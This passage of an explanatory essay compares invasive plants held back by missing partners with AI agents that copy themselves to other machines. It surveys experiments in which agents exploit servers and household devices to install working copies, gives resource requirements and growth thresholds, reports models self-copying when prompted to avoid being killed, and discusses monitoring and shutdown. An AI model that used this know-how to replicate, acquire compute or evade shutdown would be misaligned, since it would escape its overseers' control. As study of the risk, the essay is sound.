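Delavaux predicts that missing partners will hold a plant back most when the partner spreads poorly, when plant and partner depend on each other and can each pair with few species, and when the plant needs several partners at once. Needing several partners can limit a plant even if each partner is common. If a plant needs three partners, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being present, the chance that all three are present is about 51 per cent.

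Screeners will find that suitable partners are already present for most plants, so needing a partner doesn't lower a plant's assessed risk. Where the partner is absent, screeners could easily become too confident that the plant is safe. Florida's ornamental figs produced no seedlings for decades and were harmless until their wasps arrived. A cautious authority would approve such a plant only if it could keep the partner out, and would tell border inspectors to look for the partner too.

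Restricting soil is the main way to keep out fungi and bacteria. Soil from under a tree can contain many unidentified species, including some that cause disease. A laboratory culture can contain a single known strain, so an authority could choose one that suits the crop but few wild plants. Some fungi are dangerous in themselves, such as the death cap, a deadly ectomycorrhizal mushroom that people have introduced to western North America.

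Such rules will not stop every arrival. Mikola recorded foresters importing soil illegally, and fig wasps may have crossed the Tasman Sea on the wind. But a rule that only reduces the chance of arrival can still delay it for a long time. A partner with a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year has an 88 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. Cutting the yearly chance to 2 per cent reduces the 20-year chance to 33 per cent. The delay is most useful if people remove the plant in the meantime.

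### Why removal is harder

Once a fungus is in the soil, nobody has a practical way to remove it from a whole landscape. A fungicide strong enough to kill it would also harm native fungi. Cutting down its host trees stops the supply of new spores but leaves the existing ones. If nine-tenths of the spores in soil survive each year, it takes about 22 years for their number to fall to a tenth.

Tom Bruns and colleagues buried *Rhizopogon* spores in an experiment designed to last 99 years. The spores became better at colonising seedlings over the first four years.

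Partners also help plants that people want to keep. *Loss of functional diversity and network modularity in introduced plant–fungal symbioses* describes how introduced trees in New Zealand share fungi they would not usually share in their native ranges. Alders and willows share several there, and the European fly agaric has partnered with Australian eucalypts. A forester who depends on one of these trees has a reason to oppose removing its fungi, and the shared fungi can survive on one tree after people remove another.

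Moles suggests that managers might instead disrupt new partnerships between introduced plants and local species, such as those between introduced legumes and local bacteria. This would be difficult to do selectively because native legumes may need the same bacteria, so it would usually be simpler to pull up the introduced legume.

### What felled pines left behind

Removing the plant doesn't necessarily undo its partners' effects. Dickie, St John and colleagues (2013), in *Belowground legacies of Pinus contorta invasion and removal result in multiple mechanisms*, studied lodgepole pine at Craigieburn, in the mountains of New Zealand's South Island. Managers there had pulled up pine seedlings in some areas, cut saplings in others and left pines standing elsewhere. They had also felled a closed pine forest about three years before the study.

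The researchers surveyed 24 plots across the four areas and took intact soil cores from each. They planted seedlings of six species in the cores, kept them in a greenhouse for five months and then examined the roots of the species that can form ectomycorrhizas, including Douglas fir.

| What managers had done with the pines | Douglas fir seedlings with ectomycorrhizas | Average plant species per plot |
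|---|---|---|
| Pulled them up as seedlings | 0 of 6 | 42 |
| Cut them as saplings | 0 of 6 | 51 |
| Left them standing | 3 of 6 | 34 |
| Felled them as closed forest | 2 of 5 | 35 |

The difference in the share of Douglas fir seedlings with fungi narrowly missed statistical significance across all four groups. It was clear when the researchers combined the groups by whether the pines had ever formed a closed forest. Fungi were present on 5 of 11 seedlings where the pines had formed one and on none of 12 where they had not. Seedlings with more fungi also tended to be larger and have higher concentrations of phosphorus.

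Lodgepole pine had apparently left fungi that Douglas fir could use, and felling the pines had not removed these fungi. The numbers are too small to show whether felling had reduced them. Managers had also chosen which areas to treat, so the plots may have differed before the pines arrived. Douglas fir covered less than 1 per cent of the ground, so the study shows that the soil had become more suitable for it, not that it had started to take over. But Douglas fir tolerates shade, which makes it a worrying successor to the pines.

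Lodgepole pine's own fungi were present even in soil from plots where managers had pulled up every young pine. Ectomycorrhizas formed on four of the six lodgepole pine seedlings grown in that soil, and on 22 of the 24 seedlings overall. Dickie and colleagues think long-lived *Rhizopogon* spores from nearby plantations were probably responsible. Managers in this area can therefore control lodgepole pine only by removing the trees.

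Other changes in the soil outlasted the pines. Plots with felled forest had about three times as much available phosphorus as plots where managers had pulled up seedlings, and about 17 times as much nitrate, though nitrate varied widely between plots. Introduced grasses and hawkweed had replaced much of the native shrubland, and nine years after the felling the researchers found no native regrowth. The fungi may not have caused all of this, because managers left the felled trees to rot on the site, which would have released nutrients.

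The plots where managers had cut saplings had much less of this damage. They had the most plant species, their native shrub cover was higher than in the closed or felled forest, and none of their Douglas fir seedlings had formed ectomycorrhizas. The pines were already three to five metres tall when managers cut them, so managers may have several years to act, but they need to do so before the canopy closes.

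### Taking honeybees off an island

People have rarely removed an established partner, but they did on Santa Cruz Island, off California. In the late 1980s, the biologists Adrian Wenner and Robbin Thorp began following foraging honeybees back to their nests and destroying the feral colonies. Later they released *Varroa*, a parasitic mite that breeds only on honeybees, and the remaining colonies died out.

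The removal worked partly because the sea around the island kept new swarms from replacing the dead colonies. On the mainland, bees from neighbouring land would soon have moved back in. The mite also did not harm the native bees. Few invaders have a partner with an enemy that is so specific, deadly and safe to release.

The mesh-bag experiments by Barthell and colleagues suggest that yellow star-thistle set less seed once the honeybees had gone, but they didn't measure the effect of the removal directly and may overstate it. The bags that shut out honeybees also excluded any native bee as big as a honeybee, and native bees may visit star-thistle more often when honeybees are not taking most of its nectar. Even if the plants set less seed, their numbers would take time to fall, because some star-thistle seeds survive in the soil for several years.

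### When a partner is worth controlling

Controlling a partner works best if the plant can't use a substitute. Removing honeybees reduces star-thistle's seed production, but native bees can still pollinate some flowers. A fig produces almost no seed if its only pollinating wasp is kept out. The partner also has to be scarce enough for people to find and contain. A wasp in a few street trees might be, since people could in principle strip the figs until the last wasps died, but a fungus with spores in the soil of a whole district would be too widespread.

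Above all, the partner should not yet be established. Pine fungi were once not established in much of the southern hemisphere, but foresters needed them and brought them in. Authorities there would now gain little by controlling the fungi, except in the few places that spores still seldom reach. Elsewhere they have to control the pines, preferably while the trees are young.

Few invaders meet all these conditions, and those that do, such as figs without wasps, may not look like a threat. For such a plant, an authority can either guard against the partner indefinitely or replace the plant while it still can't reproduce. Replacing it is safer, because the plant can start reproducing if inspectors miss the partner even once.

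## What an AI agent needs in order to copy itself

AI self-replication means that an agent sets up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. Like a plant, a self-copying program depends on outside conditions. It needs another machine to run on, and an AI agent needs a far more powerful machine than most programs do. Since at least 2023, researchers have been testing what agents need in order to copy themselves.

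An AI agent consists mainly of a model, whose abilities depend on billions of numbers called weights, and an agent harness, the program that lets the model use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. A working copy needs both, along with software to run the model.

### What has to be in place

The most systematic list comes from *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland et al., 2025), a set of tests published by the UK government's AI Security Institute. It divides self-replication into four tasks: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining money or machines, getting the copy running on a new machine, and keeping it running.

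How hard it is to obtain the weights depends on who holds them. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access over the internet. An agent that uses one of these models normally doesn't have the weights and would first have to take them from the company. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so an agent built on one doesn't face this barrier.

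The new machine must have enough memory for the model's weights and the text the model is working on. A model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per weight. Rounding each weight to 4 bits cuts this to about 13.5 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. Large models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which can do many calculations at once. The A100 and H100, two GPUs common in data centres, come with 80 gigabytes of memory.

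A small model fits on much cheaper hardware but may not be able to do the job. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a model with one billion weights on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory. The model file was 768 megabytes. Saxton gave the model three rules and a list of three devices it could control. The model followed the rules but also tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist.

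The agent also needs inference software, which loads the weights and produces the model's output. Free programs do this, but they must be compatible with the machine's processor, operating system and drivers, and getting them to work on an unfamiliar machine can take many attempts. The harness and the agent's instructions are tiny by comparison and easy to copy.

The weights usually have to travel over a network. A file of 119 gigabytes takes about 16 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is ordinary in a data centre. At 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a home, it takes about 13 hours.

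An agent also needs a machine to run its copy on. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, gives rental prices in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). One A100 GPU costs one to two dollars an hour, and two H100s cost five to eight. A copy on one A100 would cost roughly 700 to 1,500 dollars a month. An agent could in principle earn that money, steal it or use somebody else's machine without paying. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, thought that small online jobs might bring in enough to keep an agent running, though not enough to train a new model.

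An agent needs a machine to run on, but it doesn't strictly need a way to pay for one, because it can use other people's. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from machine to machine, and released it in a laboratory network. The worm ran open-weight models on the machines it had taken over, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing extra and no AI company could cut off its service.

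Not every machine that hosts a copy of the agent needs to hold the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that machines with GPUs could run the model for copies on much weaker machines. Those copies would stop working if they lost their connection to the model.

### Early tests, in 2024 and 2025

In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, described rogue replication as a distinct kind of threat. It analyzed agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. Just making a copy is easier than that, and some fairly weak models could already do it.

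Late that year, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that agents built on two open-weight models had made running copies of themselves. The agents succeeded 50 per cent of the time with a Llama model of 70 billion weights and 90 per cent of the time with a Qwen model of 72 billion. The essay *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line* accepted that the agents had copied themselves and adapted to errors, but noted that this didn't technically meet METR's threshold. In 2025 the group reported 70 per cent success with a Qwen model of 32 billion weights. The researchers had given that agent direct access to the target machine, so it didn't have to find a machine or gain access to one.

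Black and colleagues tested a wider range of skills, with 86 tasks in 20 families. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 families, and on 9 when they used only the hardest versions of the tasks. These scores measure the chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. A model that succeeds at a task only 7 per cent of the time would reach 50 per cent on this measure, so a score above 50 per cent doesn't mean the model was reliable.

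Models did best at obtaining computers. They could navigate cloud providers' websites, choose a machine of the right size and handle cryptocurrency. They also persuaded some simulated people to give them money. But they completely failed the identity-check test, and they struggled to extract model weights protected by realistic defences or to set up copies that would keep running.

AISI's *RepliBench* explainer says that a model that can't do every part of replication probably can't replicate, but a model that can do each part separately may still fail to do them in sequence. For example, an agent that completes each step of an eight-step job 90 per cent of the time finishes the whole job only about 43 per cent of the time. Some *RepliBench* scores may have been too low, because models sometimes refused a task or reported finishing work they hadn't started.

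The conclusion in 2025 was that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. Both the scores and that conclusion are now out of date. Air and colleagues cite later figures from the institute, which show the success rate on its self-replication tests rising from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

### Copying onto servers with GPUs

Air and colleagues tested the steps together by giving an agent one prompt, which told it to gain control of another machine and install a working copy of itself there. The target machine in each run had a deliberate security weakness. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a test request, whether or not that copy could then copy itself.

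Claude Opus 4.6 set up a working copy of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model with 122 billion weights, in 81 per cent of runs, and GPT-5.4 did so in 33 per cent. They could not copy themselves because their own weights were out of reach on their companies' servers. The Qwen models in the experiment did copy themselves. The most successful was Qwen3.6-27B, which did so in 33 per cent of runs. It has 27 billion weights and fits on a single A100 GPU.

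These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times, so it produced a working copy in about 15 per cent of all its runs. Qwen3.6-27B did so in 27 per cent of all its runs.

Many runs failed after the agent had already gained control of the new machine, as the results from Air and colleagues show.

| Agent's model | Model it tried to install | Runs without a refusal | Gained control of the machine | Set up a working copy |
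|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Itself | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Itself | 25 | 36% | 0% |

The three versions of Claude gained control almost every time, and differed mainly in how well they handled the installation afterward. Opus 4 usually failed to transfer the weights. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of 37 runs and started the inference software in 26, but only 6 of those copies answered. Qwen3.6-27B transferred its weights in all 27 runs that reached that step, but failed to start the software in 11 of them.

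Air and colleagues attribute most of the open-weight models' failures at this stage to transfers that timed out and to agents that ran out of context, the amount of text a model can work with at once. They distinguish these problems from limits on the models' capability. But an agent copying itself has to handle the slow transfer of a very large file, and one that loses track during the transfer has failed at a necessary part of the task.

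In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights straight from the first machine. In some, it downloaded them from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, although nothing in the prompt suggested this. Opus 4.6 did so most often. Downloading means the first machine doesn't have to send a huge file, but it works only while Hugging Face still offers the model. Either way, once the weights have arrived, the copy can run without outside help.

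The team also tested whether copies could make further copies. In one trial, they gave a single prompt to Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. The agent installed itself on a machine in the United States, that copy installed itself on one in Finland, and the copy in Finland installed itself on one in India. The three installations took 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help. The researchers stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working.

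One completed chain shows that three hops are possible, but not how often an agent would manage them. If each hop succeeded independently a third of the time, about one attempt in 27 would get through all three. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19 per cent at the first hop, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. The machines had different weaknesses at each hop, so the decline doesn't necessarily mean that copies get worse with each generation.

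The experiment supplied much of what an agent would have to find elsewhere. The researchers provided machines with suitable GPUs and enough disk space, and told the agent which machine to try. They planted one easy weakness in each machine and left out the defences that a real company would probably have. The harness and inference software were already available as free programs, so the agent only had to copy or install them. The results are therefore good evidence that current models can do the installation, but weak evidence that they could find a suitable machine on their own.

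### Cheap household devices

GPUs of this kind are expensive, and their owners tend to look after them. Two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked whether cheaper machines would work. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested models on several kinds of hardware, including Android boxes that plug into a television.

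In the first test, a small model with 9 billion weights had to get inference software working on unfamiliar machines, and it succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. Ordinary malware often fails on devices its author didn't plan for, but an agent can read the error messages and try something else.

*Claude团队又搞事*, an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B at first succeeded in 45 per cent of attempts. When the harness passed on notes from previous attempts, later generations succeeded in 61 to 84 per cent. The researchers didn't change the weights, so the improvement came from the notes. Letting the model consult Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, because the smaller model couldn't produce useful questions.

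In a separate test, the researchers ran a larger model, with 26 billion weights, on 15 television boxes they had bought for about 55 dollars each. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory and handled two of the model's layers. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. The researchers set up the network themselves, so the test shows that such boxes can run the model but doesn't show that an agent could install it on them.

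An agent running at that speed would replicate slowly. Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), a cautious commentary on the study, estimates that setting up one copy would take 71 to 150 hours, or three to six days of continuous work. The model would produce only about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in that time. Zhou and Freeman likewise expect a population of such agents to take days to double.

The end-to-end test used eight emulated Android devices, which are software imitations of real ones. Starting from one device, GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. Zhou and Freeman report that stronger models could also complete the process. But Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that some security steps had been removed for the test, and Saxton adds that the researchers describe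 the results as an upper bound.

GLM-5.2 also installed a different model on the devices, a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The test therefore shows that a large model can spread a small one. The process could sustain itself on cheap devices only if the small model could spread itself.

Zhou and Freeman found that models with 30 billion weights or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself in a third of runs in the Palisade experiment, but it was running on a fast GPU and installing itself on another. The researchers had also arranged for a second agent to handle the installation so that the first wouldn't run out of context. A small model can apparently copy itself between well-equipped servers before it can do so between household devices.

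Zhou and Freeman projected that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026. Huxiu explains that they extended a trend in the ECI, an index of general ability, on which open models of this size had been gaining about 13.7 points a year. Huxiu also points out that a higher score doesn't guarantee success at a long practical task. By early December the projected date was only weeks away, but someone would have to repeat the eight-device test with a small model in charge to find out whether small models have reached that level.

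### When copies multiply

Like the pines, agents multiply only if each leaves more than one successor on average. Let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds and n the average number of attempts a copy makes before somebody shuts it down. The population then grows if

ns > 1, or n > 1/s

At a success rate of 33 per cent, a copy has to make more than 3 attempts on average to produce more than one new copy. At 6 per cent, the rate at the third hop in the Palisade series, it has to make more than about 17. The 33 per cent figure comes from only 48 runs, so the true rate could plausibly lie between 22 and 47 per cent, which would put the threshold between about 2 and 5 attempts.

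In this formula, the 81 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 applies only to the first generation. The copies Opus made were of Qwen3.5-122B, so the success of further copying would depend on Qwen's ability. A very capable agent can start a population this way, but the population will grow only if the model it installs is good enough at copying itself.

Air and colleagues report that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. If every attempt took an hour, a copy would have to survive for more than 3 hours to replicate once on average at a 33 per cent success rate, or about 17 hours at 6 per cent. They compare the speed of copying with the median time companies take to detect an intruder, which one industry report put at 10 days, long enough for 240 hourly attempts. But a copy would need a supply of suitable machines to use that time, and a machine running a large model around the clock is probably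 easier to notice than a quiet intruder.

The chance that an attempt succeeds, s, can include the shortage of suitable machines. Suppose only one in 50 of the machines an agent tries has the right hardware and a weakness it can use, and the agent succeeds on a third of those. Then s is about 0.7 per cent, and each copy has to make more than 150 attempts, on average, to produce more than one new copy. The one-in-50 figure is invented, and an agent might reject most unsuitable machines in seconds, but the example shows how far a laboratory success rate could fall elsewhere.

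Passing the threshold doesn't guarantee growth from a single copy. If every copy makes four attempts and succeeds a third of the time, it leaves 1.33 successors on average, but there is still about a 43 per cent chance that the line dies out, because the first few copies may all fail to copy themselves by chance. Starting with ten copies reduces the chance to about one in 4,500. A person who deliberately released many copies would therefore have a much better chance of starting a lasting population than a lone agent.

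Copies would multiply more slowly on household devices but could still reach large numbers. The researchers cite a past network of more than two million hijacked devices, mostly cheap television boxes and routers. If each copy ran on 15 devices, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies. Reaching that number from one copy takes about 17 doublings. At 71 to 150 hours each, that would take 7 to 15 weeks if no attempt failed, nobody removed a copy and devices never ran short.

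Each of those copies would also be fragile. If a model runs across 15 boxes and each has a 95 per cent chance of staying on until the next copy is ready, all 15 stay on only about 46 per cent of the time. Spare boxes holding the same layers would help, but would leave fewer boxes for new copies.

### What sceptics doubt

Rohlf argued in October 2024 that autonomous replication was extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. An agent would need computing power, storage, memory and money, and no existing model could reliably break into other systems or earn enough to rent them. Rohlf also pointed out that older computer worms had become less common, partly because the machines on the internet had become more varied and their owners fixed weaknesses faster.

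The later experiments answer parts of this argument. The worm that Guan and colleagues built didn't need money, and the 9-billion-parameter model handled most of the varied hardware it encountered. In fifteen week-long trials, the worm reached an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines on its network and went through up to seven generations. But the researchers had deliberately made that network vulnerable. *Compositional Threat Analysis* notes that isolating infected machines, cancelling stolen logins and fixing weaknesses would still stop the worm from spreading.

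A second doubt is that the most capable models need far more memory than most machines have, and their weights are not public. An agent can avoid both problems by installing a smaller open-weight model, as Opus 4.6 did, but the copy will be less capable than the original. Small models are improving quickly, so this objection is weaker than it was in 2024. It still applies to household devices. According to Huxiu, two million boxes would offer only about as much computing power as 40 H100s. A network like that would be hard to switch off but couldn't do much demanding work.

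Moving a model also creates a lot of traffic. Even a model with 8 billion weights is about 4 gigabytes when each weight is rounded to 4 bits. A television box often downloads that much video but has little reason to upload that much data, so an internet provider could notice. This signal is less useful in data centres. Air and colleagues note that their agents transferred the weights in several different ways, and that companies working with AI routinely move large models between servers. Traffic monitoring therefore seems more promising in homes than in data centres, which have the best hardware.

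The most serious limitation of the experiments is that the test machines were so easy to take over. Air and colleagues acknowledge this and say the main bottleneck is probably finding GPU servers that an agent can both reach and exploit. They reply that models' hacking skills are advancing separately and that they were testing what happens after an agent gains access. That is a reasonable defense of the copying results, but it leaves open how often an agent would gain access on a defended network, which is a required input to the growth formula.

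Defenders also don't have to stop every attempt. If each copy makes an average of 6 attempts and 33 per cent succeed, it leaves about two successors on average. Cutting either number by a little more than half would make the population shrink. Ordinary measures such as stronger default passwords on household devices, which the UK now requires, could therefore help even if some devices remain vulnerable.

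### Outside the laboratory

An agent may be able to copy itself but never try to. Wired's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) describes tests by Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan in which 11 of 32 models copied themselves when given prompts such as an instruction to avoid being killed. Air and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations. For now, a replicator is more likely to come from a person who sets an agent to copy itself than from an agent that starts unprompted.

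Zhou and Freeman wrote in October 2026 that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Two weeks later, *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a malicious agent that looked for exposed language models to hijack and recruited other agents to mine cryptocurrency. In this attack, which took place outside a laboratory, an AI agent gained the use of other people's computing power. But hijacking a model that somebody else has already installed skips the stage at which many of the Palisade runs failed, and is not evidence that an agent has copied its own model to a new machine.

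No self-sustaining AI replicator was publicly known to exist outside a laboratory by early December 2026. That is only weak evidence that none existed, because a small population on neglected devices could go unnoticed for some time.

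## Whether tools and services do for AI agents what partners do for plants

An AI agent that copies itself needs things from outside, such as a machine to run on, and can't spread without them. If someone starts a service that supplies what was missing, agents that were harmless before could begin to multiply, as Florida's figs did after their wasps arrived. Some steps in this argument for treating tools and services as partners are stronger than others.

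Every AI agent needs a computer and electricity to run. The computer is more like soil than like a partner, because it gains nothing from the agent, whereas a mutualist gains from the plant it helps. The company that rents out the computer does gain, and it can also stop renting it out. The possible partners are therefore the people and companies that supply machines, models and payments.

An agent may still spread where a service is missing, because it may find a substitute. An agent needs money to rent a machine, but the worm that Guan and colleagues built ran on machines it had taken over, so it needed none. A missing service stops an agent only if nothing else can do the same job, just as figs depend on their wasps because nothing else can pollinate them.

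*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents have to support themselves on the open internet. The researchers ran six agents for about twelve weeks, starting from a fixed balance of 600 dollars that every model call reduced. No agent earned enough to keep going, so the researchers began paying an allowance of 15 dollars a day. On day 85, a stranger bought a book of one agent's essays for 5 dollars, the first money any agent had earned outside a task the researchers set.

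The agents struggled partly because they lacked services. They ran into sign-up forms, phone checks and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to keep programs out), so the researchers had to create accounts for them. But Masumori and colleagues also blamed the agents themselves, which were good at solving problems they were given but much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep them running.

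A new partner or service can let a population spread only if it already has everything else it needs. Florida's figs lacked only the wasp, but the OpenLife agents lacked both access and income, so they still couldn't have paid their bills if a service had let them open accounts. They ran on models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and agents running on stronger models may earn more. As agents get better at earning, a missing service is more likely to be the only thing holding them back.

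### Four ways to avoid being held back

A plant can avoid being held back by a missing partner if it needs no partner, forms a new partnership, uses a partner found almost everywhere, or invades together with one from its native range. The needs of AI agents can be sorted into the same four groups, though some fit only loosely.

The copies in the experiment by Air and colleagues ran on their own weights, so they came closest to needing no partner. They still needed the machine to stay on, just as a self-pollinating weed still needs soil.

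An agent that gets its software working on an unfamiliar device resembles a plant in a novel partnership, such as the pines in Australia whose seeds cockatoos carry. The small model that Zhou and Freeman tested did this on most kinds of hardware. One of the OpenLife agents' background processes also wrote missing tools and asked a person for anything it couldn't build. The comparison is loose because a device such as a television box is not another species and gains nothing from running the agent's software.

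Public websites for sharing models and ordinary cloud companies are more like arbuscular fungi, since they serve almost anyone almost anywhere. They have also become easier for agents to use. In April 2026, the internet services company Cloudflare (2026) announced that agents could open accounts, start paid subscriptions and register web addresses on behalf of their users. A person still has to accept the terms of service, according to Neowin's *AI agents can now provision Cloudflare on behalf of their users*. An agent can therefore find a host almost anywhere if it has a human sponsor, but it has fewer choices without one.

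The closest thing to a co-introduced partner is a service that somebody builds for agents to use on their own. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) describes Conway Cloud, a market that sells agents access to servers and models. Agents pay in stablecoin, a cryptocurrency whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar, and nobody has to register or prove their identity. The same project offers a free agent template called Automaton. Agents built from it check their balance regularly, spend less when money runs low and stop when they have none.

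Conway's creator, who uses the name Sigil, complained that agents could not pay for the computers they ran on, and designed the service to fill that gap. Sigil wrote of the Automaton, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." The project introduced an agent and its partner together, much as foresters brought in pines with soil from home.

In a co-invasion, the partner also has to spread along with the invader. A hosting provider could spread by using agents' payments to buy more servers, which would support more agents. Sigil has reported buying more servers for Conway Cloud, but that doesn't show that agents' payments covered the cost. Christopher wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet verified whether the service worked at any meaningful scale.

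Large companies are also building services for agents. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, reports on Pay for Machines, a Mastercard product that could greatly increase how much agents buy. These services are for agents that act for a customer, but they also make it more normal for sellers to deal with programs.

### Agents made only of text

The comparison with plants works best for agents that copy only their instructions and memory and run on a company's model. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum essay from March 2026, describes how this could happen with OpenClaw, a free program for running agents. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. To copy itself, an agent would rent a server, install the public program, add its own text files and start the new copy. The original and the copy would then both send requests to a model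 that a company hosts.

These agents are small, so they can move quickly. Over a connection of 20 megabits per second, the 50 kilobytes of text that make up an agent take about a fiftieth of a second to send, while the weights of a 27-billion-weight model, at 16 bits each, take about six hours. But the text can't do anything without a model to run it.

Small-seeded pines make a similar trade-off. They rely on fungi more than other pines do, yet they are the most invasive. Heavy dependence on a partner therefore does not necessarily prevent spread where the partner is common.

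An agent made of text needs a model, but usually not a particular one, like a plant that can't pollinate itself but can use any bee. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that such an agent can switch to another company's model, although in March 2026 only the most advanced models could keep an agent working for long periods. One of the six OpenLife agents ran on an open-weight model on a local machine, so not every agent of this kind needs a company to host its model. Nobody tested whether that agent could copy itself.

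A harmful agent's chance of finding a company that will serve it depends heavily on how many suitable companies there are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each company has an independent 90 per cent chance of recognising and refusing the agent. The agent's chance of finding at least one that will serve it is then about 27 per cent with three companies and about 65 per cent with ten. In practice the chances would not be independent, since companies could share what they know about an agent.

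A company or government can cut off a hosted model for everyone at once. *The Next Ecology*, another forum essay from 2026, reports that the US government suspended access to two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, from 12 to 30 June 2026. Any agent that lost access and could run only on those models would have stopped working.

However, stopping an agent doesn't destroy it. Its text files remain on the server or in a backup, so it can start again when access returns, much as a fungal spore can wait in the soil for a root. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) makes a similar point about agents on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers. If such an agent runs out of money, anybody can revive it by adding more, even decades later.

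### Who gains

The plus and minus signs that ecologists use for species can also describe an agent's relations with its suppliers.

| Supplier | What the agent gets | What the supplier gets | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host that the agent pays | A machine to run on | Rent | (+,+), mutualism |
| Company whose model the agent pays to use | Output from the model | Fees, and blame if the agent does harm | Usually (+,+) |
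| Free website for sharing models | Weights | Almost nothing, at almost no cost | Near (+,0), commensalism |
| Owner of a hijacked machine | A machine to run on | Higher bills and a slower machine | (+,−), parasitism |

Whether an agent harms, benefits or barely affects its supplier helps to predict what the supplier will do. The owner of a hijacked machine has a strong reason to remove the agent. A paid hosting company has a reason to keep it and to buy more servers for others like it. The operator of a free website has little reason to add capacity for agents, or to remove them unless somebody complains.

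The sign of an interaction can change quickly. A hosting provider that accepts a stolen card looks like a mutualist until the bank reverses the payment. *From the Sorcerer's Apprentice to Crystal Nights* (Ruffini and Castaldo, 2026) applies the same signs to relations between agents and people. It classes an agent that uses idle computing power as a commensal and warns that the agent can become a competitor when that power is scarce.

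Ruffini and Castaldo also point out that stable mutualisms in nature often depend on sanctions, in which one side gives less to a partner that cheats. They suggest giving an agent access to resources only while it keeps to agreed rules. A company that sells access to a model can enforce such rules by closing an account. The owner of a hijacked machine has no agreement with the agent to enforce and can only try to remove it.

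These signs cover only the effects on the two partners, so a mutualism between an agent and its host may not benefit anyone else. An agent that pays for its hosting by running scams benefits its host but harms the people it cheats. Similarly, pines and their fungi help each other while the pines replace native grassland.

### Where the comparison fails

Unlike a pine seed, which can't carry the fungi it needs, an agent can take some of its partners with it by copying its inference software and harness along with its weights. The people who wrote the software can't take that copy back, so once the agent has it, the software works more like part of the agent than like a partner.

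Agents can also make or replace some missing tools and services within hours. A pine can't make the fungus it needs, and although plants adapt, they usually take generations to do so. An agent that failed in March because it lacked a tool may succeed in June with a stronger model that can write the tool. It is therefore risky to infer from today's failures that a missing service will keep holding agents back.

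Agents can also ask for help. The OpenLife agents requested changes to their own systems, and the researchers made some of them. *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that some people will help such agents for money, because an agent has persuaded them, or because they like the idea. Foresters similarly shipped tons of soil to help pines grow. But pines can't ask for help, and the foresters mostly wanted timber, while some people want agents to spread for its own sake.

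People can also argue about whether to supply a partner at all, as they did over the Automaton. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to it because it lengthens the feedback loop between humans and AI. The software developer Nader Dabit replied that progress in cryptocurrency had come from people building strange things before anyone understood their purpose. The people who introduced pine fungi seem to have had no such debate beforehand.

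The biggest difference is that a supplier can change a service quickly. A cloud company can close an account or alter its rules within hours. Nobody can change or remove a soil fungus that quickly, and pine fungi outlived the pines that managers felled at Craigieburn. If a service turns out to help harmful agents, its owner can usually withdraw it, so the mistake of introducing it is easier to reverse than the mistake of introducing a fungus.

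Hu and Fangting argue that nobody can switch off an agent on a blockchain in the ordinary way, because thousands of independent computers keep it running. When a program called The DAO went wrong in 2016, stopping it required a disputed change to the whole Ethereum network. They even say that eradication, a last resort against feral animals, is impossible for these agents. That claim is too strong for most agents today, because a large model runs on somebody's hardware rather than on the blockchain itself, and its owner can turn that hardware off.

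### Agents as species

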